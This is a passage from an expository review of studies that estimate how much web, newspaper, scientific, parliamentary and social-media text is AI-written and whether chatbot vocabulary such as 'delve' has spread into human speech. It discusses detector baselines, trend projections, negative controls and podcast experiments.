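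The higher estimate is probably closer to the share of English text on the web that involves AI, because it leaves out pages with almost no text and accounts for AI writing that detectors miss. Pew's 10% better describes the chance that an English page picked from the crawl shows clear signs of AI.

### All pages and new pages

All of these figures cover every page in a crawl, including old ones, so the AI share of newly published pages is much higher. For example, if a crawl contains 800 old pages without AI text and 200 new pages, 35% of which are AI-assisted, the overall share is 7%.

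When Pew Research Center looked only at pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the flagged share in July 2026 was 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl carry a date in their code. Dated pages are probably articles and blog posts more often than the rest, so the figure may not apply to new pages in general. The Internet Archive study by Dolezal and colleagues also found 35%, for new sites in mid-2025.

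Visokay and colleagues report that the search-marketing firm Graphite found an even higher share than Pew. It classified nearly half of English articles as primarily AI-generated, with little change between early 2025 and early 2026. Search Engine Journal attributes most of the difference from Pew to the samples. Graphite kept only articles and lists of at least 100 words, while Pew also counted forums, home pages and category pages, where people have less reason to use AI.

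He and Govindan count sites instead of pages. They trained their method partly on 10,000 sites that Common Crawl had archived in 2014, and it wrongly labeled 0.12% of the human sites held back for testing as AI. They dated each site by its earliest page in their sample. Among sites first seen in late 2022, 2.0% were mostly AI text. The measured share rose to 25.0% for sites first seen in early 2025 and was 20.9% for early 2026. The apparent decline probably reflects the switch to LLMs whose text Binoculars misses, so He and Govindan treat their figures as lower bounds.

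Some of these sites are older than ChatGPT. Among 34,172 sites with enough dated pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, 14% shifted clearly towards AI-like scores after the release. When He and Govindan shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% showed such a shift. One site about employee benefits kept the same author name and topics, but its later posts were shorter and more formulaic. A site's age is therefore poor evidence that people write its current text.

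### Newspapers

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram's commercial detector on 186,507 online articles from 1,528 newspapers, published between mid-June and mid-September 2025. It flagged 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, or 9.1% in total. The total flagged share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

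This sample has no articles from before ChatGPT. The baseline comes from a separate collection, starting in August 2022, of 44,803 opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Pangram flagged five of the 5,029 pieces published before December 2022, a false-positive rate of 0.10%. It flagged 3.4% of the pieces from 2025. Four months are too short to show a trend, but the baseline only has to show how often Pangram flags human opinion writing, and 5,029 pieces are enough for that.

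If the same rate applied to the larger sample, false alarms would account for about 0.1 of the 9.1 percentage points. With an assumed sensitivity of 90%, the corrected share would be 10%. But that rate comes from polished opinion pieces in three national papers, which are a poor match for local news. Newspapers were already using templates for weather and sports reports before ChatGPT, and weather had the highest AI scores of any topic. Running the detector on the same local papers from 2019 would show whether such reports cause false alarms. Advance Publications, which owns many of the papers, discloses that some of its weather coverage involves AI.

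Russell and colleagues compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labeled human and half AI-generated. GPTZero agreed with 98.4% of the human labels and 78.4% of the AI labels. If GPTZero were right in every disagreement, and these rates held for the whole sample, the overall share of AI-generated articles would be about 8.6%, so the total does not depend much on which detector is better. However, the two detectors share some methods and could make some of the same mistakes. Pangram's developers are also among the paper's co-authors.

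Pangram flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish, and 8% of those in English. Machine translation could explain this gap if it made human writing look like AI. To test that, Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 articles into 12 languages. Translation was far more likely to remove a flag than to add one, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. But Pangram may therefore miss some AI articles that a newsroom has translated.

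Even a correct flag may not mean that the reporter used AI. One article that Pangram classified as human-written contained a quotation that looked AI-generated, perhaps because the source had used a chatbot to write it. Enough such quotations could presumably lead Pangram to classify an article as "mixed" even if the reporter wrote the rest without AI.

A similar baseline check in medicine gave a higher false-positive rate. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026) finds that a detector flagged between 0% and 2.2% of articles in each month before generative AI became popular, and 11.2% in March 2025. Subtracting the highest early rate from the March 2025 figure still leaves about 9%.

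### Social media

Most social media posts are too short for a detector, so the available figures describe long posts on particular sites.

LinkedIn appears to have a lot of AI writing. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) ran the AI detector Open Pangram on 995,629 posts of at least 50 words from June 2025 to February 2026. On average, these posts scored 0.91 standard deviations higher than posts from 2012 to 2022. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random recent post would score higher than a random old one about 74% of the time.

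That comparison doesn't show what share of posts AI wrote, because Wu and colleagues use the score to measure how heavily AI was involved and don't count posts above a threshold. For example, an average score of 0.49 for American authors does not mean that AI wrote 49% of their posts. For a share, they cite another estimate from 2026 that more than 40% of long LinkedIn posts are AI-generated.

Reddit seems to have much less AI text, though the best data are older. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined 51 large communities from 2022 to 2024 with Fast-DetectGPT, another detector based on predictability. It included only texts of at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left 9 million of 38 million comments, and counted a text as AI-written only if the detector gave a probability of at least 99%. AI text was marginal overall. The highest monthly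 shares were 8.5% in a community for teenagers, in February 2023, and 7.7% in one for men's fashion that July.

These estimates are low because the threshold is strict, and they leave out the short comments that make up most of Reddit. But some of the peaks may be false alarms. La Cava and colleagues describe AI use in the teenagers' community as high in every period they analyzed, and call its members early adopters. Their data begin in January 2022, though, eleven months before ChatGPT. If the detector was already flagging many comments then, it was probably reacting to how teenagers write on Reddit, and the correction would have to subtract the rate at which it flagged that community's comments before ChatGPT.

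## Ruling out other causes and projecting the baseline forward

Researchers can use word counts and corrected detectors to establish that text changed after 2022, but to attribute the change to LLMs, they also have to rule out other causes. The pandemic had just changed what scientists wrote about, AI became a popular research topic, conferences grew quickly, and publishers altered their rules. Any of these can make a word more common even if no author uses an LLM.

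| Other explanation | How it could look like AI | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A trend already under way | The word was rising before 2022 and kept rising | Compare the rate of change before and after the release, and repeat the test with false dates |
| Covid | Unusual years bend the baseline, and the projection continues the bend | Fit the trend again without those years |
| New topics | A growing field brings its own vocabulary | Measure within each topic, or use words that have no subject matter |
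| A different mix of countries and journals | Groups that always used the word more now supply more of the text | Hold the mix fixed, or follow the same journals |
| Translation tools | More authors translate a draft instead of writing in the language | Look for traces of translation, and see which words translation adds to old texts |
| Editorial rules | New headings or length limits change many papers at once | Run the method on years before ChatGPT, and look for jumps at particular journals |

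Holding the mix fixed takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose a word appears every year in 10% of abstracts from one country and 20% of those from another. If the second country's share of the corpus grows from half to three quarters, the word's overall frequency rises from 15% to 17.5%. Weighting the two countries equally, as in the first year, brings it back to 15%. The other explanations are harder to test, and no single check covers them all.

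### Whether the rate of change shifted

A word that was already becoming more common will be more frequent after 2022 whatever LLMs did. An interrupted time series allows for this by comparing slopes instead of averages. Hanna Hubarava and Benjamin Ineichen used one in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, which covers 638,937 preprint abstracts up to April 2026. Three groups come from arXiv and start in 2015: artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology. The fourth comes from the medical server medRxiv and starts in June 2019. For each feature of the writing, they fitted

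*y* = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*I* + β₃*T*

Here *y* is the feature's average in a given month, and *t* counts months from the start of the series. *I* is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on, and *T* counts the months since. β₁ is the slope before the break, β₂ is any sudden jump at the break, and β₃ is the change in slope. If a word's frequency rose by 0.1 a month before the break and by 0.4 a month after it, β₃ is 0.3. A simple before-and-after comparison would also attribute to ChatGPT the 0.1 a month expected from the earlier trend.

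To compare features, Hubarava and Ineichen divided the change in each feature's yearly slope by that feature's standard deviation before the break. The yearly change in the use of "across" increased in all four groups, by 3.1 to 6.1 standard deviations. Words also grew longer. On the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which converts the length of words and sentences into a US school grade, the yearly change in difficulty increased by 0.54 grades for AI abstracts and 0.17 for medical ones.

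"Delve" shows no significant change in slope because its use rose and then fell, and a single straight line fits a peak badly. The researchers therefore also projected the earlier trend through 2023 and 2024 and measured the gap between that projection and actual use, which picks up temporary surges.

They then moved the break to January of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. If the method found equally large changes at those dates, the result for 2022 would mean little. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the largest change came at the real date, November 2022, but the method also found changes at the false dates. For "across" in AI abstracts, the change was 3.0 with a break in 2018 and 4.8 with one in 2021, compared with 6.1 at the real date.

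Hubarava and Ineichen interpret this as a sign that the writing was already drifting, but data from after ChatGPT's release could also explain it. They describe moving the break but do not mention removing the months after the release. If those months stayed in, the slope after a false break in 2021 includes the real surge of 2023, and the effect gets stronger as the false date approaches the real one. The figures for "across" follow that pattern, so they can't show how much of the drift came before the release. A test using only data from before the release would measure that.

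New topics don't seem to explain the shift. The researchers sorted each group's abstracts into at most ten topics and fitted the model separately within each topic. The changes were largest in topics related to deep learning and language models, but they went in similar directions in the other topics. This analysis doesn't measure how much of the overall change came from some topics growing at the expense of others.

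Even a clean break in the trend in November 2022 would rule out only causes that were already operating steadily. Hubarava and Ineichen write that "temporal alignment does not establish that LLM use caused the observed changes" and name machine translation, editorial practice and fashion as possible contributors. The medical group has the weakest baseline because most of its months before the break fall during the pandemic.

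### A year that should show nothing

A negative control is a period, word or group that AI cannot have affected, so any effect the method finds there is an error. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Ahron Lee's study of 398,296 abstracts, used 2022 as a negative control. Lee ran the whole procedure on that year, using 2018 to 2021 for the trend. The largest excess over the expected share for any style word was 0.7 percentage points, for a verb meaning "be", which appeared in 61.6% of abstracts against an expected 60.9%. In 2026, the verb for "suggest" appeared in 21.4% of abstracts against an expected 5.3%, an excess of 16.1 points.

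In an early run of the control, the phrase "conclusion and suggestions" appeared about 33 times as often as expected in a year before ChatGPT. Some journals had begun to require abstracts with labeled sections, and the phrase was one of the labels. Lee removed such labels from every year. Without the control, it would have been easy to attribute a similar format change after 2022 to LLMs.

Because the mix of journals changed over time, Lee kept only the 1,853 journals, out of 2,282, that had at least five abstracts in both the baseline years and the later year. Use of "suggest" also rose in 91% of the 482 journals with enough abstracts to compare individually, so a few unusual journals can't explain the increase.

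Lee used two checks to test whether new topics explained the 33-point excess for a set of 47 marker words in 2026. Keeping only the words that three language models all classified as style reduced the excess to 14.7 points. Pairing each 2026 abstract with the most similar older abstract from the same journal gave an excess of 34.1 points. The second check is more informative because it directly compares texts on similar subjects, whereas the first discards any word that even one of the models did not classify as style, including words that LLMs may have added.

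The articles' English abstracts also help test whether new topics or authors caused the change. Lee found that marker words were more common than projected in the English abstracts in 2023, but the Korean abstracts of the same articles didn't begin to change until late 2024. A new research topic or group of authors should have affected both versions at once. The delay makes more sense if authors first used LLMs for English, or if the early models' Korean was poor or less distinctive.

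Two findings count against translation as the cause in Korea, where it is a plausible explanation because an author might write in English and then translate. Phrasing typical of translated Korean became rarer as the marker words became more common. Lee also had three LLMs translate English abstracts from 2019 into Korean, and "suggest" appeared in only 8% to 12% of the results, about half its frequency in real abstracts from 2026.

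Lee applied the same method to Vietnamese abstracts, but the control failed. In 2022 the phrase for "this article" exceeded its projection by 9.1 points, while no word on Lee's list for 2025 exceeded its projection by more than 3.7. The verb for "emphasize" did reach 11 times its expected frequency, well above any ratio in the control year, but Lee gives no AI share for Vietnamese because the sources had changed too much to estimate one.

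Another useful check is whether LLMs produce the change in question. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes work by Mak and Walasek on 4,820 student reports from 2016 to 2025. They had GPT rewrite reports from before ChatGPT, and the rewrites reproduced several of the changes seen in later reports. Lee ran a similar test and found an exception. "Structural" rose from about 2% of Korean abstracts to 15%, but five LLMs used it in no more than 6% of their texts under any of 16 sets of instructions. Other models or prompts may explain the rise, or LLMs may have had little to do with it.

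### Control words in 34 languages

Words can serve as negative controls too. Juzek had an LLM complete news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in 34 languages and compared its endings with the real ones. For each language, he took the 20 words that the model overused most and 20 control words that it used about as often as journalists did. If a corpus had gained more leftover code, for example, both sets of words should have become rarer.

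Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the AI-favored words became 15.1% more frequent on average, while the control words became 4.5% less frequent. The AI-favored words became more frequent relative to the controls in 28 languages. The difference is slightly smaller when the controls are also matched by part of speech, so that a verb has a verb as its control. Those controls became 2.5% less frequent, and the AI-favored words rose relative to them in 26 languages.

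In eight languages, however, the AI-favored words became rarer. Their frequency fell by 33.2% in Persian, 29.9% in Japanese and 22.2% in Korean. Lee found that Korean scholarly writing had barely begun to change by the end of 2024, which makes the lack of a rise in Korean less surprising but doesn't explain a fall of more than a fifth. The likelier cause is a change in which news sites supplied the sentences, but this can't be checked because the corpus doesn't record its sources.

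Control words can't fully protect against such a change. If a corpus gains business news and loses sports reports, "innovative" will become more frequent, while the frequency of an ordinary control word may not change. The same kind of change that lowered the figures in Persian could have raised them in Romanian, where the AI-favored words rose by 88.9%. Statistical significance can't rule this out, because the samples are so large that all 34 shifts are significant, including the declines. The average across many languages is more persuasive than the result for any one language, because the sources are unlikely to have shifted in the same direction in most countries.

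### Forty-four years of one conference

Most studies have only a few years of earlier text, so they can't show whether a shift is unusual by historical standards. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich et al., 2026) examined all 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. CHI 2024 was the first edition whose papers could have been written with ChatGPT, since they were submitted in September 2023. The study compared 2024–2026 with 2021–2023, then ranked the difference against 37 earlier shifts between neighboring three-year periods.

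The average word grew from 5.36 to 5.63 letters, the largest shift on record. Variation in sentence length hardly changed, and it changed less than in almost every earlier period. Without the long record, it would be hard to tell that an increase of about a quarter of a letter is large.

To separate style from subject matter, Kosch and colleagues trained a classifier on function words such as "of" and "is", which appear in papers on any topic. Given one paper from before the 2024 boundary and one from after, it would put them in the right order about 86% of the time. With a false boundary in 2014, the figure was 58%, close to guessing. "Delve" was nearly as common in 2024 papers that never mentioned language models as in those that did, so authors were not just quoting chatbots.

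The long record also shows a problem with the timing. The researchers estimated from the data the year in which each trend broke, and the trend in the share of long words broke in 2021, in papers submitted in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. CHI had also abolished its page limit for 2021, so authors had less need to be brief. Papers became longer, but word length grew about as much in short papers as in long ones. The increase in paper length therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the new rule may have changed how people wrote in other ways.

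The conference grew from 746 papers in 2021 to 1,703 in 2026, and newcomers may write differently. Following the same authors over time would test this directly, but Kosch and colleagues did not do so. They conclude that LLMs sped up a change already under way.

The estimate of how much LLMs contributed depends on the baseline. Flesch reading ease, on which a lower score means harder prose, fell by only 2.9 points between 1982 and 2020, to 32.3. It then fell to 28.3 by 2023 and 18.6 by 2026. Continuing the slow decline up to 2020 gives an expected score of about 31.8 for 2026, which leaves 13.2 points to attribute to LLMs. Continuing the faster decline of 2020 to 2023 gives 24.3, which leaves 5.7. If a one-time change of rules caused the faster decline, it would probably have slowed without LLMs, and their contribution would be between 5.7 and 13.2 points. The 2026 score is also provisional,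 because some odd changes in punctuation that year may have come from how the publisher produced the papers.

### How quickly a projection goes stale

Every year after 2022 takes the projection further from the data behind it. Suppose a word's yearly frequency scatters around a straight line with a standard deviation of σ. A line fitted to the five years from 2018 to 2022 then has a standard error in year *t* of

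σ × √[1/5 + (*t* − 2020)²/10]

This is about 1.05σ for 2023 and 1.95σ for 2026. The formula covers only random scatter and assumes that the true trend stays straight.

Lee measured the error directly by projecting from early years to later years that also predate ChatGPT. The table shows the largest false excess at each distance, in percentage points, next to the largest excess Lee found in the real data. The last two columns include only words that reached at least 1.5 times their expected frequency.

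| Years projected | False excess, any style word | False excess, at least 1.5 times expected | Year of real data | Excess in that year, at least 1.5 times expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2023 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 2024 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 2025 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 2.2 | 2026 | 16.1 |

The Korean excess has so far grown much faster than the error. But a gap of 3.5 points is convincing two years into the projection and would be much less convincing after eight. The four-year test had only two baseline years, while the real projection uses five, so the true error for 2026 is probably smaller than the one in the table. Nobody can run a four-year test with five baseline years, because it would need abstracts from 2014 and Lee's data begin in 2017.

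Covid adds to the problem because it falls inside the usual baseline. If the pandemic raised a word's frequency by one point in both 2021 and 2022, a line fitted to 2018 through 2022 would overestimate the expected frequency for 2026 by 2.2 points and underestimate the excess by the same amount. A temporary dip would make the excess too large. When Lee dropped 2021, the largest excess for 2026 only moved from 16.1 to 16.4 points. Assuming no trend gave 19.5 points.

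A modest error matters more when the excess is small compared with the word's ordinary frequency. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* puts the expected frequency of "these" at 0.33 for December 2025, which gives a lower bound of 0.25 for the AI share. If the word would have grown by one percentage point a year more than the trend predicts, the expected frequency after three years would be 0.36, and the bound would be

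(0.50 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.14 / 0.64 ≈ 0.22

An error of three points in the projection therefore lowers the bound by more than three points. If the same error continued for another three years, the expected frequency would be 0.39, and if half of abstracts still contained the word, the bound would fall to 0.18.

Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that their projection becomes "more tenuous" with time. People who read a lot of AI prose may start to copy it, which would make marker words more frequent in unassisted text, while others may avoid those words, which would make them less frequent. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger but expect both to be smaller and slower than the effect of LLM editing. That assumption was reasonable for 2023, but it gets weaker the longer people are exposed to AI text.

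### Why marker words expire

Even with a perfect projection, a marker word stops being useful if AI-assisted text no longer contains it. At CHI, "delve" went from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024 and back to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 over the same years. Of 17 published marker words that Kosch and colleagues checked, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only six were still above double their earlier level in 2026.

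One possible reason is that writers avoid words known as signs of AI. Geng and Trotta explain the decline of "delve" from April 2024 this way. Other researchers had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, but the model wasn't released until May. "Significant" and "additionally" kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta had listed both words in a paper that attracted less attention than those by Liang and colleagues. Few readers would suspect such ordinary words, though, so the difference may be due to how noticeable a word is as well as to publicity.

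Particular words are easy to avoid. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini not to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing" while revising abstracts, it used them much less but did not stop completely.

The other reason is that developers replace their models. Kosch and colleagues favor this explanation for CHI because some marker words became less common and others didn't. The best evidence for it comes from Lee, who asked several models to write Korean abstracts from 2019 titles. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, used the verb for "contribute" in 77% of its abstracts, while two OpenAI models from 2026 used it in 5% and 6%. In real abstracts, the verb rose to 11.9% in 2025 and fell to 7.8% in 2026. The verb is so ordinary that few Korean authors are likely to have deleted it to avoid suspicion.

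Avoidance better explains the sudden turn in spring 2024, while new models better explain the broader turnover by 2026. Some words may also last longer because they suit the genre. Kousha and Thelwall suggest in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) that authors accept "underscore" because it sounds academic, and are more likely to replace "delve" or "showcase".

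Geng and Trotta recommend measuring common words instead, including those that LLMs avoid, such as "is" and "are". But projection errors are largest for common words. In Lee's tests on years before ChatGPT, very common words accounted for nearly all the largest false excesses. If a word appears in 60% of abstracts, a 2% relative increase raises that share by more than a percentage point. Rare words are easiest to project, but they tend to be the conspicuous ones that authors learn to delete.

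### Collecting new writing without AI

Researchers could replace an aging projection with new text written in 2026 by people who demonstrably had no AI help. For example, students could write essays by hand in an exam hall, or volunteers could write on computers without an internet connection while software records their keystrokes.

Exam essays differ from most published prose. The writers, many of them students, answer a set question in an hour or two, without sources and with little time to revise. If researchers compared these essays with journal abstracts from the same year, they would mainly find the differences between exams and journals. Asking authors to declare that they wrote without AI would yield more natural text, but nobody could verify the declarations, and people who refuse to use AI may be unusual in other ways too.

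A better use for supervised writing is to compare it with older writing from the same exam. Suppose a word appeared in 4% of supervised essays in 2019 and 5% in 2026, a rise of a quarter. If the same word appeared in 8% of ordinary coursework in 2019, the expected figure for 2026 is 10%. If the actual figure is 20%, the excess is 10 percentage points. This method assumes that people's habits changed at the same rate in both settings, rather than that an old trend continued. That assumption can also fail, because a student with time to look for a more impressive word at home may not find one in an exam.

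The new sample also measures something slightly different from the old projection. Its writers had no AI help that day, but they have been reading AI text for years. Suppose that, without LLMs, "these" would have appeared in 33% of abstracts, but unassisted authors now use it in 36% because they picked it up from AI prose. The right bound for the AI share is then 22%, but LLMs would still have caused the full 17-point gap between 33% and 50%. Supervised writing helps estimate the AI share, but only text from before LLMs can help estimate the full effect.

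Results from short tasks may not carry over to published work. Kosch and colleagues note that much of the evidence that LLMs make writing more uniform comes from controlled tasks, and they did not find the same loss of variety in the vocabulary of CHI papers. They suggest that researchers adopt the tools unevenly and edit the output.

Studies that use AI detectors have no sample of current human prose on which to count false alarms. Supervised writing could still provide one. Researchers could run a detector on exam essays from 2019 and 2026. If it flagged more of the 2026 essays, people would have begun to write more like LLMs, and a correction based on old text would overstate the AI share. The test would not cover false alarms caused by menus and templates on web pages, which exam essays don't have.

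## Telling people's own language from text written by AI

Supervised essays show how people write without AI, but they take effort to collect, and an exam is an unusual setting. Conversation is a much larger source of unaided language, and millions of hours of it are online as podcasts.

Counting marker words such as "delve" in documents can't separate a rise in the share of text written by AI from a change in people's own vocabulary. Hardly anyone consults a chatbot between sentences in a live conversation, so AI writes almost none of what people say there. If "delve" becomes more common in live conversation, people's own vocabulary has probably changed.

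### Speeches that an LLM may have written

This reasoning fails when people read aloud. Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches* quotes a British MP who complained in September 2025 about "ChatGPT turning a handout into a speech". Ars Technica's *Canadian legislator reads out apparent LLM response in floor speech* (2026) describes a member of New Brunswick's legislature whose speech included what looked like a leftover prompt instruction.

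Nobody knows how common this is, but politicians' written work gives some idea. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a classifier on British and Swedish texts from before ChatGPT and on LLM-written versions of them. The classifier made only one mistake on a large set of motions from 2021, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*. Almost one in ten motions from 2025–2026 contained some AI-assisted text. The researchers chose written texts over speeches because transcripts can keep traces of spontaneous talk, which are hard to get an LLM to imitate for the training examples. They note that a member may also read out a speech that an LLM wrote. Transcripts typically leave out filler words and correct the grammar, which removes some of the evidence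 that a speaker was improvising.

Marker words in political speeches are ambiguous in the same way as those in documents. The LessWrong post *how does congressmember use ai* tracks them through ten years of speeches in the US Congress, and its author acknowledges that a rise can't prove AI use. A rise also can't prove that members' own vocabulary changed.

Academic talks have a similar problem. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared abstracts and talks from machine-learning conferences. Eight words that ChatGPT favors, such as "significant" and "crucial", became more common in both. The trend was weaker in the talks, but the increase there was still 5.8 standard deviations above the average for groups of similarly frequent words. However, researchers presenting a paper are likely to repeat some of its wording, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge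 that some speakers may have used an LLM to prepare their talks or slides.

### Finding spontaneous conversation

Hiromu Yakura of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development told Scientific American that about a year after ChatGPT came out, he noticed himself using "delve" more and wondered whether other people were too. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for an answer in academic talks and podcasts. In a new version in July 2026, they rebuilt the study around podcasts and tested more strictly whether the speakers were improvising.

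They began by measuring which words ChatGPT prefers. They had three OpenAI models polish, improve or clarify scientific abstracts, then compared the proportion *p* of texts containing each word before and after editing:

GPT score = ln[*p*(edited) / (1 − *p*(edited))] − ln[*p*(original) / (1 − *p*(original))]

"Delve" had the highest score, above 4. A score of 4 means that editing multiplied a word's odds of appearing in a text by about 55. If 0.1% of the originals contained such a word, about 5% of the edited versions would.

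The researchers then collected 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes from January 2017 to April 2026. They kept an episode only if software found at least two speakers and four exchanges in a ten-minute slice from the middle, which left 931,450 episodes. Because two hosts can also read from a script, three assistants listened to clips from 399 episodes and rated how spontaneous they sounded, based on hesitations, repetitions and self-corrections. Five or more of these in 30 seconds counted as spontaneous. The researchers trained a classifier on these ratings. It was about 90% accurate on episodes held back for testing, and it accepted 824,634 episodes.

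Yakura and colleagues transcribed all the audio with one program instead of using YouTube's transcripts. They had found that "um" suddenly became more common in those transcripts around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its software. They also used an LLM to discard uses of a word in the wrong sense, such as "Swift" in Taylor Swift.

### A counterfactual made from other words

Yakura and colleagues built a synthetic control to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. The control is a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT probably didn't affect and whose combined frequency followed the same trend as that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. Economists have used the same method, with data from other states, to estimate how much Californians would have smoked without the state's tobacco-control program.

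The researchers kept only the half of the vocabulary that ChatGPT neither strongly favors nor strongly avoids. They also removed the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", since people who switch from "explore" to "delve" say "explore" less. From the rest, they took the 100 words whose use over the previous six years had followed the most similar path. They then chose the weights that matched "delve" most closely, with no negative weights and a total of 1. For science and technology podcasts, the result was

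expected "delve" = 0.24 × "arc" + 0.20 × "dose" + 0.16 × "convey" + 0.12 × "trauma" + 0.11 × "Mars" + smaller terms

where each word stands for the logarithm of the share of episodes containing it. The mixture looks odd, but the words don't need to be related to "delve". They only need to show how its use would have continued.

The table compares the actual use of "delve" with its synthetic control in two periods. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

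| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22% to +63%) | −15% (−35% to +8%) |
| Education | +32% (−5% to +75%) | −11% (−40% to +31%) |
| Business | +31% (0% to +67%) | −30% (−50% to +3%) |
| All categories | +9% (−15% to +32%) | −35% (−57% to −7%) |
| Sports | −7% (−40% to +41%) | −38% (−68% to +13%) |

To see how easily such a gap could arise by chance, Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure with each of the 100 control words in place of "delve". In science and technology podcasts, none departed from its synthetic control as sharply as "delve" did, which gives a *p*-value of 1/101, or about 0.01.

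The early rise is clear in science and technology, borderline in business and uncertain elsewhere. Yakura and colleagues write that people have absorbed ChatGPT's vocabulary "at a population scale", but the figures for "delve" don't support a claim that broad. The best evidence comes from people who talk about technology for an audience, and they probably read more AI text than most.

The result doesn't depend on "delve" alone. In science and technology podcasts, 36 words were in the top 1% by GPT score. After ChatGPT's release, 28 of them began to rise relative to their synthetic controls, 13 clearly, including "boasts", "meticulous" and "surpassed". On average, growth relative to the controls sped up by about 7% a year, which adds up to roughly 11% over 18 months. When the researchers shuffled the GPT scores among the words at random, the average speedup rarely exceeded 3% a year. Leaving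 out "delve" lowers the actual average only slightly.

Yakura and colleagues also tried 28 false release dates, each with two years of data before it and 18 months after. All the data came from before ChatGPT, which avoids the problem with the false dates that Hubarava and Ineichen tried on preprint abstracts. None of the false dates produced as large an average change as the real one. With only 28 false dates to compare, the lowest possible *p*-value was 0.034, which is the value they found.

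Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech. If podcasters had absorbed ChatGPT's style as a whole, some of those words should have declined. A simpler explanation is that people pick up words they encounter often but don't notice which ones are missing.

### Borrowing a chatbot's words

Podcast trends can't show how a word gets from a chatbot into someone's speech, so Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment in April 2026. The 496 participants played a picture game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. They saw six pictures, worked out from the chatbot's typed messages which one it was describing, and then recorded a spoken description of that picture.

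The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use only one word from each pair of everyday synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "repair" and "fix", and they chose that word at random for each participant. Over 12 rounds, each participant encountered nine of these words four times.

The participants then spent three minutes on number and spatial puzzles before describing three new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the words it had introduced at a rate 36 percentage points higher than the words it had not introduced. When they later had to choose between two labels for each picture, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed the pattern in its vocabulary.

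Because the choice of synonym was random, neither fashion nor the participants' earlier habits can explain the difference. This is much better evidence of cause and effect than the podcasts provide, but only for an effect lasting minutes. Yakura and colleagues interpret it as a sign of "entrenchment rather than transient alignment", meaning that the words had begun to settle in long-term memory, but three minutes of puzzles can't establish that. The participants were also describing pictures for an imagined future player of the same game, so they had some reason to keep using its vocabulary. Recording the same people a month later, in a different setting, would better test whether the words last.

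*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) tested a related effect over several tasks. People discussed a dilemma with an LLM and then wrote advice about it. Their advice shared more words with the messages the LLM had sent them than with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. It also covered a narrower range of meaning than their earlier writing, but that narrowing was gone when they wrote about a new dilemma without an LLM. This fading doesn't contradict the picture experiment, because it concerns meaning, not individual words, but it makes it risky to assume that whatever people pick up from a chatbot stays with them.

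People also borrow words from each other, and the effect Yakura and colleagues found was about as large as in studies of human conversation. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) likewise found that people in real ChatGPT conversations adapt their language to the model about as much as they would to another person. Earlier research cited in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) suggests that people match a partner's vocabulary more closely when they believe the partner is a computer. Even if the effect is no stronger with a chatbot, the consequences could be different, because a popular chatbot can move millions of people toward the same words, while friends influence each other's vocabulary in many directions.

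### A smaller study with synonyms as controls

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, looked for marker words in 22.1 million words from 17 popular podcasts, most of them about science and technology. They listened to a sample episode of each podcast to check that the conversation was unscripted. They used 1,326 episodes, half from before 2022 (mostly 2019 to 2021) and half from 2023 to 2025.

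The researchers looked for 34 marker words in the transcripts and found 20. As a group, these 20 became about 23% more frequent. As a control, the researchers also counted 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve". These became only about 3% more frequent, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

Synonyms of the marker words are useful controls because they suit the same topics, so a shift toward scientific subjects should affect both groups. Yakura and colleagues excluded synonyms because a marker word may replace its synonym, which makes the gap between them too large. The synonyms as a group did not decline here, so that doesn't seem to have happened much.

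"Delve" rose by 47%, almost the same as the 44% that Yakura and colleagues found in their larger study. The smaller study's increase was not statistically significant because there were only about 30 uses before and 50 after, too few to rule out chance.

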